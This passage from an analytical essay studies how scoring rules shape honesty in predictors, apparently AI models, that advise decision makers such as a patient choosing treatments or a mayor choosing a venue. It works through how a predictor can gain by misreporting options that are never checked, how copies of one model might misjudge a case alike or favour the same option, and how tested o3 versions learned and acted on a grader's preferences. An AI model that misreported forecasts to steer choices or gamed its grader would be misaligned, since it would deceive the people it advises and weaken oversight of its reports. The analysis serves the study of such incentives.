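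Predictors can mislead patients when they are wrong about which outcomes patients would reject. Suppose both predictors assume that every patient would hate to lose her speech, so they don't study C and guess that it cures half the people who take it. The next patient values being cured but mute at 0.9. C is actually worth 0.81 to her, but the guess puts it at 0.45, so she takes A, which is worth 0.5. The clinic then finds that both predictors described A perfectly, and nothing in the result suggests that she missed a much better treatment.

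If the guess had been too optimistic, she would have chosen C, and the error would have counted against whoever made the guess. Careless errors can therefore last when they make an option look worse than it is.

Competition can correct the mistake if one predictor understands her better than the other. If that predictor studied C and reported it truthfully, she would take C, and the predictor would expect to beat the guess by 0.37 under the log score. But two copies of one model would probably misjudge her in the same way. A clinic could instead tell the predictors which treatments she is seriously considering, which reveals something about her values but less than a utility function would.

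### A predictor that doesn't know what she wants

Oesterheld argued that a decision scoring rule gives a predictor a strict incentive to report honestly on every action if it has no idea what the patient's utility function is. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem that such rules can draw out only an average, because the theorem assumes that the predictor knows her utility function. When it doesn't, a false prediction for an action has to get the average utility right under every utility function she might have.

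On the raised scale, if she rates the mute cure at 0, the false 60-20-20 row for A averages 1, the same as the true row. Suppose the predictor thinks she is equally likely to rate the mute cure at 0 or at 0.4. If she rates it at 0.4, the false row averages 1.08 and the true row still averages 1. Under the rule that gives a reward of *m* · *y* − *m*²/2, this error lowers the predictor's expected reward by 0.0032 in that case, or by 0.0016 averaged over both cases. Every other false row for A also gets at least one of the two averages wrong, so two possible values for the mute cure are enough to make reporting the true row for A strictly best.

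For the other treatments, whether a row affects the predictor's payment depends on what it thinks her values might be. C's row does so only if the predictor believes she might value the mute cure at more than about 0.56 on the original scale, because at any lower value she takes A. B's row does so only if the predictor believes she might rather stay ill than get well, because B and A have the same possible results and A brings recovery twice as often.

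| What she cares about | A | B | Coin toss between A and B | C | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a healthy recovery, worth 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | A |
| Only staying ill, worth 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.1 | B |
| Only the mute cure, worth 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | C |

If the predictor considers all such tastes possible, along with the ones in between, honesty about A, B and C is strictly best, as Oesterheld said. But the argument fails for the coin toss. Whatever her utility function, the toss's value is halfway between those of A and B, so A or B is at least as good. She never has a reason to choose the toss over both, and the clinic never scores the toss's row.

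The predictor is limited in what it can predict about the toss. If it predicted a 60 per cent chance of recovery, a patient who wanted to recover would take the toss, and the predictor would be penalised for that prediction. But it could predict that the toss will lead to A nine times out of ten, or any other mixture of the remaining rows, because a mixture can't look better than its best row.

So Oesterheld's claim holds only for actions that are the single best choice under some utility function the predictor considers possible. The exceptions include ordinary treatments as well as literal coin tosses. If the patient can also go home untreated, B's row is exactly what she would get from a coin toss between A and going home, so nobody has a reason to take B over both. And if a thousand treatments differed only in their recovery rates, only those with the highest and lowest rates could be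 best for anyone. A predictor could know nothing about her values and still have no strict reason to describe the other 998 accurately.

Oesterheld thought the claim was also true of zero-sum scoring. It is, with the same kind of exception, if the predictors share the same beliefs about the treatments. In equilibrium, both predictors must be right about every treatment that some possible patient would take, because otherwise an honest rival could expect to win. Hudson proves a similar result for a decision maker who chooses partly at random. A patient's choice also looks random to a predictor that doesn't know her values.

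Zero-sum scoring handles the coin toss slightly better, because it also works for people who prefer a toss to either option, as the clinic with one dose did. If the predictors think she might have such a preference, they have to describe the toss honestly too.

A single predictor that the clinic scores only on accuracy can still gain by misreporting when it is unsure what the patient values. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to value the mute cure at −0.5 or at 0.6. If it reports every row honestly, she takes A in the first case and C in the second, and its expected log score is −0.509. If it instead says that A works for only 20 per cent of patients, she takes B in the first case and still takes C in the second, which raises its expected score to −0.444. The clinic can't fix this by dividing the score by the chance of each choice, because those chances exist only in the predictor's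 beliefs.

### Whether the ignorance can last

A modern language model is unlikely to be ignorant of what people want. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictive models of the world, which includes the people who read their forecasts. Hudson expects developers to use such systems to predict human preferences, among other things, as they already do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested learned a grader's preferences from invented documents and acted on them. A predictor that works for the same clinic for long enough can also learn from its own payments what people want.

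It is easier to keep information about one person's values from a model than information about people's values in general. A model can learn from McNeil and colleagues' paper that some people would give up some chance of survival to keep their speech, but not whether this patient is one of them. The clinic could withhold anything that hints at her preference, such as that she sings. But some of these details, like her age or other illnesses, also help predict how well a treatment will work, so withholding them would make the forecasts worse.

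The predictor's remaining uncertainty is about matters on which people differ, such as how bad it is to lose one's voice. This gives it a reason to be honest about both A and C, but almost none to be honest about B, because it knows that practically everyone would rather recover. If it thinks one patient in a million prefers to stay ill, reporting that B works for 10 per cent of people instead of 25 lowers its expected score by about a hundred-millionth of a unit. That is technically a strict incentive, but it is too small to justify even a moment's research. Deliberate ignorance is therefore least useful for the options that nearly everyone would reject, which are the ones a predictor already had the least reason to study.

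### Predictors with a stake of their own

So far the predictors have cared only about their payments, but an expert may also want a particular decision for private reasons. In an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. In a later version, a company's strategy officer asks the head of a division how much demand there will be for a new product that would add to the division's influence.

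If the mayor knows exactly how much the forecaster gains from each decision, she can pay the forecaster an ordinary accuracy score minus that gain. The forecaster's total reward then equals the accuracy score, so the forecaster does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best has this form. The mayor doesn't need to reveal how she decides, because she can promise to subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision she makes.

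Usually she will know the forecaster's stake in each decision only to within a range. Boutilier proves that if each range has width δ and she always subtracts the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most δ by lying. (If she picks a number from each range with no fixed rule, the limit is 2δ.) Under a quadratic score, a forecaster that exaggerates the chance of rain by *d* lowers its expected score by *d*², so it will never exaggerate by more than √δ.

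To see how this harms the mayor, suppose she values a dry ceremony in the park at 1, a wet one at 0, and the hall at 0.6 in any weather. She should hire the hall if the chance of rain is above 40 per cent.

| Width of the range for the stake, δ | Largest exaggeration | Mayor's largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 points | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 10 points | 0.10 |
| 0.0025 | 5 points | 0.05 |
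| 0.0001 | 1 point | 0.01 |

If δ is 0.01, the forecaster might report 40 per cent when the true chance is 30, and the mayor would hire the hall, worth 0.6, when the park was worth 0.7. Because of the square root, to halve the damage she has to either know the stake four times as precisely or make the accuracy score four times as large. Lies matter only if they move the forecast across the threshold, so Boutilier suggests making the score penalise errors most heavily near it.

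Hiding the threshold reduces the forecaster's incentive to mislead but doesn't remove it. Suppose the forecaster stands to gain 0.01 and thinks the mayor's threshold is equally likely to be 40 or 50 per cent. A report of 40 then has only an even chance of working, so it is worth making only if the true chance of rain is within about 7 points of 40, instead of 10. Boutilier makes this point about secrecy in general, and it also applies to a patient who keeps her values to herself.

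The bounds require a forecast that can be checked whatever the decision. The mayor can check a rain forecast wherever she holds the ceremony, but the clinic can't check a prediction about an option the patient doesn't take. If a single predictor wants the patient to take B and so makes A sound worse than it is, the patient never takes A, and no deduction based on A's result can punish the lie. The bounds also require a limit on how much the predictor stands to gain from the decision. A company can reasonably guess what a division head stands to gain, but nobody knows how to set such a limit for a goal that an AI system might have picked up in training.

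Under the other methods, too, a large enough private benefit can change the advice. A consultant who gets a tenth of the patient's rating expects only 0.025 more from A than from B, so any private benefit from B above 0.025 is enough to change the recommendation. With half the rating, the benefit would have to exceed 0.125. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument for giving an expert half the gain was about the cost of research, but a larger share also makes the expert's advice harder to change with private benefits.

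Under zero-sum scoring, to get B chosen, a predictor has to report that B works for more than 50 per cent of patients. Against an honest rival, it loses 0.13 under the log score by doing so. To get this patient to take C, it would have to misreport its predictions so that C looks better than A by her values, losing at least 1.06. These losses assume that the rival is honest, but a second copy of the same model may not be if both copies favour C for her.
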